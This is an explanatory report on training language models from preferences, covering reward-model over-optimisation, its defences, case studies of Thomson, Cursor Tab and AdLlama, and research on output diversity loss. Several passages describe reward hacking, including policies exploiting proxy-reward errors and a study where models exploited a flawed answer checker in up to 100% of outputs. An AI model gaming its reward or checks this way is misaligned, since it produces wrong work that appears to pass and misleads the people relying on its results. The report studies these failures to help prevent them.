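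The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score followed simple curves, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

- Choosing the best of n answers: gain = d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The number a describes how fast quality rises at first, and b describes how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. Choosing the best of n answers gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. Quality peaks when d, the square root of the divergence, is a/(2b), and the whole gain is gone when d is twice that. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, quality would peak at 4 nats, or roughly the best of 150 answers, and by 16 nats the policy would be no better than when it started. The best-of-n curve was fitted to data for up to 1,000 answers and correctly predicted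 results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more data both raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times did not help, while four times as much data helped substantially. A larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training, but did not over-optimise more.

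Gao and colleagues give two main reasons for the gap between the scores. The first is random error in the proxy. If errors vary as much as true quality does, about half of any increase in the proxy score comes from selecting answers the proxy happens to overrate. This slows improvement but does not make answers worse. The second reason, to which they attribute most of the later decline, is that the policy produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, the longer answer may have been better in every training pair, but the policy can write answers so long that this pattern no longer holds.

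### What work since then has changed

Using DPO instead of a reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the quality of models trained with DPO and similar methods follows the same curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that quality can start to fall before the first pass through the training data is complete.

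*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even a reward model trained on unlimited pairs may not lead to the best policy, because those pairs come from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theory, the best possible improvement is proportional to the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Moving further from the reference model therefore helps only up to a limit set by the amount of preference data.

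The researchers tested the effect of the amount of data using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality when the labels had no errors, and about 95% to 96% when random noise had changed a third of them. A curve based on the logarithm itself fitted almost as well in some tests, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both curves flatten quickly. They selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, and used no human preferences.

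### Why small in-house datasets make it worse

The theory also shows how much a small dataset reduces the room for optimisation. The upper limit on optimisation depends on p, the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When p is higher, the reward model learns more about other prompts from comparisons made for one prompt. The table applies the limit with an assumed p of 1%.

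| Comparisons | Divergence beyond which the limit stops rising | Largest possible gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.4 nats | 2.2 standard deviations |
| 5,000 | 4.6 nats | 3.0 standard deviations |
| 50,000 | 6.9 nats | 3.7 standard deviations |
| 500,000 | 9.2 nats | 4.3 standard deviations |

These are theoretical maximums, and real gains will be smaller. But the table suggests that 500 good comparisons could give a useful share of the benefit of 500,000, provided that training stops much earlier. An organisation that copies the settings of a large public recipe could easily train past that point. Specialised fields may have an advantage because their prompts are similar. If a firm drafts only liability clauses, each comparison may be relevant to more of its prompts.

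Experts in law and medicine often disagree, which makes their preference labels noisy. With noisy labels, Aouad and colleagues expect the predicted pattern to appear only with more comparisons, so a small dataset is less useful. Gao and colleagues found the threshold of 2,000 comparisons using older models with no earlier preference training, so an organisation that starts from a good general reward model may need fewer. Basing the score on a few chosen features, as Nath and colleagues did, may also help, because it leaves fewer irrelevant patterns for the policy to exploit.

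### How well the defences work

Stopping early is the easiest defence. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked much like early stopping. Quality levelled off sooner but was no better at a given divergence. Developers of specialised models already take this precaution. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits GSPO to a single pass through the data. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, leaves the learned reward until the last stage so that the policy has less time to exploit it. Its developers also penalised length, left out prompts the reward model could not score reliably, and checked the score on separate prompts every five steps.

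Testing on separate prompts does not reveal a flaw in the reward model if the same model scores the answers. Expert judgements would be a better check. Having lawyers compare 100 pairs of answers at each of five points in training would cost about $5,000, at the earlier estimate of roughly $10 per legal comparison. The margin of error with 100 comparisons is about 10 percentage points, so this would catch a serious decline but not a slight one.

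An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and can lower the score when their results differ. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, prevented over-optimisation when choosing the best of n answers. With PPO, these methods reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. Averaging the scores did not prevent over-optimisation in the best-of-n task when a quarter of the labels were wrong. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports similar protection with less computation, using one reward model with three output layers.

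A later test, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), was much less favourable to ensembles. On summaries of Reddit posts, an ensemble with a penalty for disagreement achieved a win rate of only about 6%, even with larger reward models, while a method that holds back updates where the reward model seems unreliable achieved 60%. The ensemble may have suited that setup badly, but the result shows that ensembles don't always work. The reward models in an ensemble can also share a mistake if they learn from the same pairs. If a firm's lawyers consistently prefer longer memos, every reward model trained on their choices may reward length.

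Collecting new labels addresses the cause more directly, because experts judge the kind of answers the policy now gives. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this with a gold reward model and found that over-optimisation decreased with each round, although the improvement began to level off after three. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most reliable approach, but it limited how far the policy could be optimised. An organisation that can afford 6,000 comparisons may therefore do better to collect them in three rounds of 2,000 than all at the start. With only 1,000 comparisons, splitting them could leave the first reward model too weak to be useful.

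When new labels are too expensive, developers can adapt the reward model to the policy's current answers using the pairs they already have. The off-policy correction study did this by changing how the reward model learned from those pairs, and reached a higher final reward than standard PPO. This method cannot supply expert judgements about faults absent from the original pairs, such as a new kind of misleading citation.

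Verifiable rewards are usually harder to exploit than a learned score, and developers can use both, much as HuatuoGPT-3's developers combined verifiable rewards with rubrics. How they combine the rewards affects whether a model can still score well with a wrong answer. Aryabhata 2 multiplies its accuracy reward by its format reward, so a neatly formatted answer that scores zero for accuracy earns no reward. If a tax firm instead added its scores for the amount due and the explanation, a good explanation could make up for a wrong amount.

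Automatic checks have flaws too. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied training with a check that accepted some wrong answers. In one set of experiments, the share of answers that exploited the check ranged from 5.1% to 100% across conditions, and accuracy ranged from 92.6% to zero. A stronger KL penalty did not always help. In one case where training was already reducing the exploitation, raising the penalty's weight, β, to 0.3 cancelled that benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty kept the policy close to the original model's mix of correct answers and exploits, which was worse than the mix training would otherwise have reached.

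## How organisations do it: law, software and advertising

Thomson Reuters, Cursor and Meta have each published an account of training a commercial language model on preferences. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research and news, took its preferences mostly from material written by lawyers. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, learns from which suggestions its customers accept. Meta uses clicks on Facebook advertisements.

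### Thomson: the stages and what they cost

Thomson Reuters launched its model, Thomson, in August 2026. The larger version started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. In their technical report, Chen and colleagues put the computing cost of the final training run at under $450,000. That is about 1% of the project's total cost of about $40 million, which includes staff, experts, suppliers and experiments.

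| Stage | What the model learned from | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Value realignment | Expert edits and model rewrites | 210 |
| Continued pre-training | Legal, news and general text | 36,337 |
| Two DPO stages | Preference pairs, mostly built by models | 1,002 |
| Two reinforcement learning stages | LLM judges and automatic checks | 50,504 |

The two DPO stages used about $5,000 of computing, based on the average cost of the final run. Preparing the preference pairs almost certainly cost much more.

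### Value realignment with expert edits

The first stage changed how the model discusses politically contested subjects. Qwen3.5 scored 51.5% on Thomson Reuters' test of political neutrality. The team and Imperial College London found a direction in the model's activations that separates sensitive prompts from neutral ones, and edited the weights to suppress that direction.

Experts then asked an early version of the model questions and corrected its answers to fit a public written constitution for AI. They edited answers with small faults and rewrote those with the wrong conclusion or framing. Each corrected answer formed a preference pair with the model's original. To get more pairs, the team had three open-weight models rewrite other answers to fit the same constitution, and used an LLM judge to discard rewrites that were evasive or out of date.

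The team trained on these pairs with DPO, trying β values of 5 and 10. These are much larger than the 0.1 used in earlier examples because this version of DPO averages the log-ratios of an answer's tokens instead of summing them. For a 100-token answer, a β of 10 on the average is equivalent to a β of 0.1 on the sum.

The neutrality score rose to 85.3%. General ability on 18 benchmarks stayed within a point of its starting level, and the model's refusal rate for unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 points. But on a larger safety test of 11,167 prompts, many of them adversarial, the pass rate fell from 95.9% to 78.8%. Later stages raised it to 93.4%, still below Qwen's score. Nobody had checked the larger test's automatic grader against human judgement, but the drop is large enough to suggest that the refusal test missed real damage.

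### Continued pre-training and merging

The team next trained the model to predict 200 billion tokens of text. About a third came from the company's own documents, such as case law and guidance for practitioners. Another third consisted of rewrites of those documents by language models, and the rest was general text meant to preserve other skills.

This training still weakened general abilities, so the team merged the new weights with the weights from before it. Gentler training also reduced the damage, but the model learned less law. After the later stages, the gently trained model was no better than one that had skipped continued pre-training. Heavy training followed by a merge that kept a smaller share of the new weights worked best.

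### Turning expert documents into preference pairs

Chen and colleagues went straight to DPO without a separate SFT stage, because they had found that such a stage quickly eroded other skills. They added an SFT term to the DPO loss, weighting it heavily where an answer had to match a fact or format exactly, and little or not at all for matters such as style, where many answers can be good. The term also counteracts DPO's tendency to lower the probability of the chosen answers.

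Many of the pairs for the first DPO stage came from documents that experts had written for other purposes:

1. An LLM judge selects passages with enough substance to support a difficult question.
2. A model writes a question that the passage answers, and includes all the facts needed to answer it.
3. Several models, including the one being trained, answer the question without seeing the passage.
4. A judge that can see the passage picks a chosen and a rejected answer.

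The team produced some of the answers with a critic model that had read the expert's passage. At each step, the critic gave the model in training one hint, such as a flaw to fix, without showing it the passage, so the model wrote the reasoning itself.

Another method uses a language model to map each court opinion as a network of facts, issues and legal rules. In one example, the issue was whether prosecutors who had allegedly directed a police investigation were immune from being sued. The chosen answer lists the rules that the court applied to that issue or to the facts behind it. The rejected answer lists other rules from the same opinion, such as the rule on when a municipality is liable. The rejected rules are also correct statements of law, so the model being trained has to learn which rules are relevant.

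The team also had a judge rank answers from several open-weight models to make pairs that would refresh general skills. It then used an automated search to decide how much of each kind of data to include. The best mixture for a 35-billion-parameter model would have done worse on the large model than the mixture chosen by hand, so an organisation that relies on small trial runs can choose the wrong mixture.

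The first DPO stage had mixed effects, shown here as relative changes in score:

| Skill | Change |
|---|---|
| Legal summarisation | +5.6% |
| Legal reasoning | +4.7% |
| Multilingual tasks | +9.1% |
| General reasoning | +5.1% |
| Mathematics | −2.0% |
| Coding | −2.9% |
| Writing | −3.3% |

The writing tests measured quality, so the fall does not show whether the model's writing became less varied. The finished model scored higher than Qwen on a different writing test (80.3% versus 77.9%) but remained worse at coding.

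### Turning tool-use errors into preference pairs

The second DPO stage taught the model to do legal and news research with search tools. Thomson's research system has a planner that divides the question, researchers that search for evidence, a step that condenses long documents, and a reporter that writes the result.

A common error was to answer from memory without searching. Given a set of Reuters queries and a full set of search tools, Qwen3.5 did this on its first turn 81.4% of the time. After the first DPO stage, the rate fell to 14.0%. GLM-5, another open-weight model, did it 0.4% of the time. A typical report written from memory cited seven invented web addresses.

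To correct this, the team gave several models the same partly finished research tasks. A simple program then sorted the answers into chosen and rejected pairs by checking whether each had called a search tool, without assessing which would lead to a better report. In one task, about reform of the Arctic Council, the chosen answer began three searches, while the rejected one discussed the council's history and cited invented Reuters links.

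For summarisation and report-writing tasks, a judge scored how well the sources supported each answer. The team paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.10. One rejected summary stated that courts let certain lay helpers speak only "in exceptional circumstances", a condition missing from the source.

The team had no reliable measure of how well a model planned or decided when to search further. For these steps, they usually chose the answer from the model with better overall research scores, without judging the answers themselves. The resulting preference pairs therefore reflect the stronger model's typical behaviour more than any lawyer's preference.

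Most of the human feedback in the DPO stages was therefore indirect. Lawyers wrote the documents, research questions and rubrics, but models wrote most of the answers, and models or programs usually chose between them. Lawyers also judged answers directly. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) describes thousands of hours in which they chose the answer that would better serve a client, given the client's position, the jurisdiction and the stage of the matter. Lawyers who had recently been in practice also taught the model commercial priorities, such as that an indemnity clause is often crucial in a commercial contract but rarely matters in a confidentiality agreement.

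### Calibrating and screening the judges

Thomson used GSPO for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, although many of the rewards came from LLM judges. The first stage trained the model on single steps, such as writing a report from evidence already gathered, and the second trained it on whole research tasks.

For open-ended legal work, judges scored four to six criteria from 1 to 7, and the team combined the scores with a geometric mean. One serious weakness therefore lowers the result more than it would with an ordinary average. Scores of 7, 7, 7 and 1, for example, have an ordinary average of 5.5 but a geometric mean of 4.3. A response that was not the requested type of document received zero. The judges could not look up the law, so they graded the reasoning, and the team used separate rewards to check the citations.

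The reward for factual support gave a claim 1 point if its cited source fully supported it, 0.1 if it had no citation and 0.05 if the source was irrelevant. Adding an irrelevant citation to an uncited claim therefore lowered the score slightly. During training of the smaller version of Thomson, the share of fully supported claims rose from 47% to 65%, and the share without citations fell from 13% to about 1%. The share of claims that contradicted their sources hardly changed.

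The researchers compared the scores from several grading methods with those of four experienced legal experts. A judge that gave one overall grade had a correlation of 0.35 with the experts, while a method called DeCE reached 0.78. DeCE measures how many of an answer's claims the reference answer supports and how many of the required points the answer covers. Experts revised about 12% of the criteria that DeCE had extracted automatically. These correlations come from questions with expert reference answers, so judges may be less accurate without them.

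The experts also had to agree with each other. Kardos-Nyheim warns that training on their raw judgements would teach the model "an averaged version of several incompatible standards". Chen and colleagues recommend that experts first label 5 to 10 difficult examples independently, discuss their disagreements and revise the instructions. The experts then label the rest alone, and a neutral expert settles any deadlocks. This process should remove misunderstandings, but the neutral expert's label can still hide a reasonable minority view.

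Repeating these expert checks after every change to a judge would be too expensive, so the team first screened judges by signal-to-noise ratio. An LLM judge may give the same answer different scores. If this noise is as large as the differences between answers, reinforcement learning will reward answers largely at random. GSPO makes the problem worse because, like GRPO, it magnifies small differences.

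The test has a judge score several answers to each prompt several times. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is then:

SNR² = (variance between different answers' scores ÷ variance between repeated scores of the same answer) − 1

The formula subtracts 1 because the variance between answers also includes the judge's noise. Suppose repeated scores of the same memo have a variance of 0.01. If scores of different memos have a variance of 0.05, SNR² is 4 and SNR is 2. If scores of different memos also have a variance of 0.01, SNR is zero and the judge's scores don't distinguish the memos.

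Chen and colleagues found that the ratio helped predict whether a reward would improve during training. They used it to reject noisy judges and decide which tasks needed a larger judge or more reasoning. But a high ratio only shows that a judge is consistent. A judge that always scored longer memos higher could easily have a high ratio, so they still needed experts to check that the scores reflected quality.

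### What the tests of Thomson found

Thomson Reuters ran a blind comparison in which 35 attorney editors (lawyers who write and edit legal material) wrote 3,035 requests based on their daily work. Each editor saw an answer from Thomson beside one from a competing system and chose between them or declared a tie.

| Competitor | Legal requests: Thomson preferred | Legal requests: competitor preferred | General requests: Thomson preferred | General requests: competitor preferred |
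|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 29% | 59% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64% | 28% | 43% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 33% | 47% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 26% | 46% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 30% | 50% | 31% |

These results compare whole systems, and Thomson could search the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while its competitors searched the web. The editors rated Thomson's legal answers 5 to 10 points higher for completeness, but the systems' ratings for legal soundness were within 2.4 points of each other. Thomson Reuters employs about 1,500 attorney editors, so the raters were probably its own staff and may have favoured answers in the company's style.

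The effects of the tools and the training are hard to separate. On legal requests, editors preferred the full Thomson system to a version with only news search by 57% to 24%. Yet they were almost evenly split, 41% to 40%, between the full system and the model with no tools or detailed instructions. The study did not include the original Qwen model with the same tools, a comparison that would have shown how much the training helped.

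Automated tests did compare the two models under the same conditions. Thomson's average across all areas was 78.5%, up from Qwen's 73.0% and just below Claude Opus 4.8's 79.5%. On a benchmark of long legal tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, training raised the score from 70.6% to 85.7%.

Chen and colleagues describe coding as the only area with mild forgetting, where the score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%. In their results, factuality also fell from 76.2% to 73.7%, and robustness from 66.7% to 60.3%. The robustness score combines two tests. One checks whether a model notices that a question lacks necessary facts, and Thomson improved on it. The other checks whether a model refuses when a user tells it to build an argument on an overruled case. If the two tests count equally, Thomson's score on the second fell from about 81% to 63%. Most of the damage appeared after value realignment, and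 later training repaired only part of it. A law firm would probably care more about this fault than about the drop in coding.

The smaller open-weight version also improved on legal tasks and got worse at coding. Its legal average rose from 72.7% to 75.2%, while its coding score fell from 39.8% to 37.4%, according to Thomson Reuters' model card, *Thomson-1.0-Small*.

### Cursor: learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

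Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion with one key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how Cursor trained the tool. Cursor Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so the company can collect far more judgements from programmers than any panel of experts could provide.

A suggestion that the programmer doesn't want is a distraction, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing. Cursor's post gives an example of a reward that teaches this. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

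0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore maximises its expected reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 20% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.05, and one with a 40% chance has an expected reward of 0.15. Cursor needs no separate reward model because each user's decision provides the reward directly.

This kind of reinforcement learning needs users' responses to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor releases each new version to users, collects their responses and trains again. Releasing a version and collecting the responses takes about 1.5 to 2 hours.

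The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but were interrupted less often. The acceptance rate does not measure whether the code was correct. A model could raise it by sticking to obvious edits, and we cannot tell from the published figures whether this happened.

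Cursor's Composer models carry out longer programming tasks, for which accepting or rejecting a single suggestion provides little information. Composer can learn from whether its code works, unlike Tab, which learns from whether someone wanted the suggestion. The company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pre-training followed by reinforcement learning on realistic software tasks. Lorica's *What I learned from companies training their own models* (2026) reports that Cursor chose the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 as its starting point after testing candidates on coding knowledge and Cursor's own code. Cursor then trained Composer in isolated coding environments with tools like those in its product.

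### Meta: learning from clicks

Meta offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their ad text in several ways. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues describe training a model called AdLlama for this tool. Advertisers had often run the same ad with different wordings, so Meta could compare the wordings' click-through rates (the share of views that led to a click). The researchers treated the wording with the higher rate as the preferred one and trained a reward model on these pairs. They then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama to write text that the reward model scored more highly.

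Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks with nearly 35,000 advertisers, who created about 640,000 variations of their advertisements. It randomly assigned each advertiser to AdLlama or to an earlier model trained only to imitate selected advertisements. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.03). An advertisement that would have received 30 clicks per thousand views would receive about 32.

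This is stronger evidence for preference training than the Thomson comparison. Both groups of advertisers had the same tool, and the main difference between the models was reinforcement learning on click data. The clicks also came from members of the public who were responding to real advertisements and had no stake in the result. But a click may not lead to a sale, and a misleading headline can attract clicks while harming the advertiser.

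Advertisers with AdLlama also created more ad variations, which the researchers take as a sign of satisfaction. The number of variations does not measure how much they differed, because ten versions of one idea count as ten variations. Only some advertisers in the test had the new model, so the test cannot show whether its wording would work as well if all of them used it.

### What each company optimised and checked

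| | Thomson | Cursor Tab | AdLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of preferences | Lawyers' documents, edits and rubrics | Programmers' decisions | Readers' clicks |
| What training optimised | Judges' scores, citation checks and tool use | Accepted suggestions, minus a penalty for rejected ones | Predicted click-through rate |
| Published checks | Tests of general skills and safety, and a blind comparison by experts | Acceptance rate and number of suggestions | Randomised test of clicks |
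| Published evidence on variety | Best score among up to eight answers | None | Number of variations, but not how much they differed |

Thomson Reuters checked most thoroughly for damage to other skills. It needed to, because its customers expect one model to research, draft and follow instructions. Cursor Tab has a narrow task, so it would hardly matter if it became worse at writing essays. AdLlama's task is also narrow, but variety is part of what its users want, so the lack of a published measure of variety is a more serious gap. Thomson Reuters did check that DPO had not lowered the best reward among several sampled answers, but this measures the quality of the best answer more than how much the answers differ.

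The companies also differ in whose preferences they can use. Cursor and Meta learn from people who use their products. Thomson Reuters uses no customer data for training, as LawNext reports, and has its own experts recreate the kinds of work customers do. This protects confidential documents, but the model may learn the priorities of legal publishers better than those of law firms.

### The case against training a model

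Thomson Reuters uses its own model, Thomson, for only about 5% to 10% of the AI processing in CoCounsel, its assistant for lawyers, chief technology officer Joel Hron told Lorica. CoCounsel still uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for much of the rest. LawNext reports that Thomson is the default only for Tabular Analysis, which reviews large sets of documents, and that customers' administrators can choose another model even there.

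The low share partly reflects how new Thomson is, and Hron expects it to grow. It may also be a sensible division of labour, since a cheaper specialised model is most useful for repetitive, high-volume work. But if a company with more than 3,000 legal and tax experts still relies mainly on other firms' models, a typical law firm should not expect to replace them with its own.

An organisation can also get much of the benefit of training by using more computing power on each answer. Chen and colleagues had the original Qwen model write three answers and then combine them into a fourth. This raised its average across four groups of tests from 65.1% to 71.2%, close to the 71.9% that Thomson reached with a single answer. The method costs about four times as much per request, so training makes more sense for a company with millions of requests than for one with a few thousand.

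A trained model also needs replacing as better starting models appear. Thomson Reuters changed its open-weight starting model nearly six times during the project, according to LawNext. The company designed its training process to be repeatable, and much of the $40 million went on work it can reuse. A smaller organisation would have to keep enough staff, preference data and tests to repeat its own training, or general models would become better than its specialised one.

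Training is easier to justify when a general model cannot learn what it needs from a prompt. Lorica describes how C3 AI, a business software company, tried using general models to write code for its private programming system. With retrieval alone, the models passed 11% of the company's tests. Adding agents and tools raised this to about 60%, but each response took around two minutes. C3 AI now uses its own model for this work and general models elsewhere.

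An organisation that mainly needs a model to match its experts' preferences can try something much smaller than the full Thomson process. The value realignment stage used 210 GPU-hours, or roughly $1,100 of computing at the average rate for Thomson's final run. Experts' time would cost more, and the fall in the safety score shows that even a short stage needs thorough testing. But a firm could find out whether training on its lawyers' edits helps before paying for continued pre-training or reinforcement learning.

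## How narrowing is measured, and what the experiments found

Thomson Reuters, Cursor and Meta published little about whether training made their models' answers more alike. Researchers have studied the question more closely in general-purpose models. They usually sample several answers to each prompt before and after training, and calculate how much the answers differ. The result can depend on the measure, because a model can vary its wording while repeating the same idea.

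### Wording, meaning and logic

Per-prompt diversity is how much the answers to one prompt differ, and across-prompt diversity is how much the answers to different prompts differ. Suppose an advertising agency asks a model for ten slogans for a bank and ten for a shoe shop. If each client gets ten versions of one idea, per-prompt diversity is low, even if the two ideas have nothing in common. If all twenty slogans follow the same formula, across-prompt diversity is low as well. The agency would notice repeated ideas in a single session, but might need months of work for different clients to notice a repeated formula.

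Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured per-prompt diversity in wording, meaning and logic:

| Aspect | What software calculates | How to read the score |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The number of distinct words and phrases in all the answers, adjusted for length | From 0 to 1, where higher means more varied |
| Meaning | The average embedding distance between answers | 0 means the same meaning, 1 means unrelated |
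| Logic | Whether answers imply or contradict one another, according to a trained classifier | 0 means they imply each other, 1 means neither, above 1 means they contradict |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Embedding distance is one minus this cosine.

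Embedding distance can miss differences that matter to a professional. In the earlier example of two liability clauses, only one capped the supplier's liability for data breaches. The hospital could lose a lot of money by signing the wrong one, but the clauses share a subject and most of their wording, so their embeddings would probably be close. A logic score might detect the contradiction. But Karouzos and colleagues compare the first sentence of one answer with the first sentence of the other, the second with the second, and so on, so their score could miss it if the drafts put their terms in a different order.

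### Effective numbers, pass@k and reward@k

The Vendi score converts similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. Software puts the similarity of every pair of answers in a square table, divides the table by the number of answers and finds its eigenvalues, which show how the variation is split among independent directions. The eigenvalues add up to one, so their entropy can be calculated as it is for probabilities. The score is e raised to that entropy, measured in nats. Sixteen answers score 1 if they are all identical, 16 if they are all unrelated, and 2 if they are eight copies each of two unrelated answers.

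A Vendi score is better for comparing models on the same prompts than for counting a model's ideas, because answers to the same prompt share a topic and are always somewhat similar. If 16 answers each had a different idea but every pair had a similarity of 0.7, the score would be only 3.9.

Other measures show how much a user gains by sampling more than once. For tasks with a correct answer, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem in a set on each attempt, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts at each problem, model A's score rises to 99.9% and model B's stays at 50%.

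Many professional tasks have no single correct answer, so Chen and colleagues tested Thomson with reward@k, the expected best reward among k sampled answers. Suppose a judge scores four summaries 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. Reward@1 is their average, 0.875. Reward@2 is the average of the best scores in the six possible pairs, 0.917. Reward@4 is the highest of the four scores, 0.95. If every reward is either 0 or 1, reward@k is the same as pass@k.

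### Narrowing, fewer mistakes and model collapse

Diversity can fall simply because a model makes fewer mistakes. If a base model gets 8 of 16 answers to a problem right, the 8 wrong ones probably add a lot of variety. A trained model that gets 15 right will look less diverse even if it can still solve the problem in as many ways. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured the embedding distance between correct answers alone. If that distance falls too, the model has probably lost valid alternatives.

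No automatic check can identify bad slogans or essays, so the result depends on how researchers judge quality. Karouzos and colleagues report that *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that preference-tuned models keep more diversity among their high-quality outputs. A base model's range is little use to an agency if most of its slogans are unusable.

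Model collapse is a different process from the narrowing that preference training causes. It happens when developers repeatedly train each new model on the output of the previous one. Karouzos and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who found that rare kinds of text gradually disappear. This can happen by chance, without anyone preferring one answer to another. If a phrase has a 1% chance of appearing in each text, a sample of 100 texts will miss it 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample cannot learn the phrase from it. An organisation that repeatedly trains on its own model's drafts could suffer both effects.

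### Early evidence, and a model that had no RLHF

People began arguing about mode collapse before they had good evidence about its cause. In 2022 a widely read post on the forum LessWrong, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept giving nearly the same answers to open questions, and attributed this to RLHF. It later emerged that OpenAI had instead trained the model by supervised fine-tuning, partly on answers that people had rated highly, so the example could not show that reinforcement learning had caused the lack of variety.

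In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning using a learned reward model, on summarisation and instruction following. Models trained with reinforcement learning produced less varied answers to each prompt, and their answers to different prompts were also more alike. However, they performed better on unfamiliar prompts.

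Later studies traced the loss of variety to different stages of training. According to Karouzos and colleagues, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) attributed the loss in creative tasks to the reward stage, while other researchers attributed narrowing in stories to DPO and in reasoning to SFT. These studies used different models and training data, so their findings may all be correct for the cases they tested.

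SFT can narrow outputs without any preference training. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters on public sets of instructions and answers, and found that the range of outputs shrank. The models included versions of OLMo 2, Mistral and Pythia that had only been trained to predict text. Using such models helps isolate the effect of SFT, because many openly available models have already had further training that their developers don't fully describe.

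### Following Olmo 3 through each stage

Karouzos and colleagues had an unusually good opportunity to compare the stages, because the developers of Olmo 3 released its training data and a copy of the model after each stage. The researchers tested 13 of these copies, all with 7 billion parameters. They included the base model and three lines of training:

- **Think** models write out their reasoning before they answer. In the SFT stage, they imitated about 2.3 million answers from just two other models. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
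- **Instruct** models answer directly. They started from the Think model as it stood after SFT, imitated about 2.2 million answers from a wider range of sources, and then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- **RL-Zero** models skipped SFT and DPO. Their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, mathematics, general instructions, stories and contested questions of value. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and removed any written reasoning before comparing them. The table shows the percentage of the base model's average embedding distance that each stage removed or restored.

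| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7% | 93% |

The Instruct line started from a model that had already lost 62% of its variety. Fine-tuning on more varied sources restored some of it, so the −38% for Instruct is what remained of that earlier loss, measured against the base model. DPO then removed 23% in the Instruct line but only 4% in the Think line, which probably had little variety left. The effect of a training method therefore depends on the model's earlier training.

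An organisation usually starts from a model that has already had SFT and preference training, so most of the narrowing may have happened before it collects its first preference pair. In-house DPO might then remove little more variety, or it might remove much of what remains, as DPO did in the Instruct line.

The results also differed widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 44% of the base model's diversity on short news summaries. On school mathematics in the same line, DPO raised diversity by 21%, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%. The table shows how much diversity remained at the end of each line.

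| Task | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short news summaries (XSum) | 20% | 18% | 94% |
| Contested values (PRISM) | 22% | 22% | 95% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 28% | 23% | 105% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 30% | 45% | 95% |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 37% | 37% | 100% |
| Geometry (MATH-Geometry) | 62% | 51% | 92% |

The low figures for contested values are worrying for professions in which reasonable people disagree, but embedding distance does not show which views have disappeared. The final Think model's answers to these questions still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, with a logic score of 1.04, compared with 1.09 for the base model and 0.95 for the Instruct model. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the Think model's contradictions reflected a range of opinions or inconsistency.

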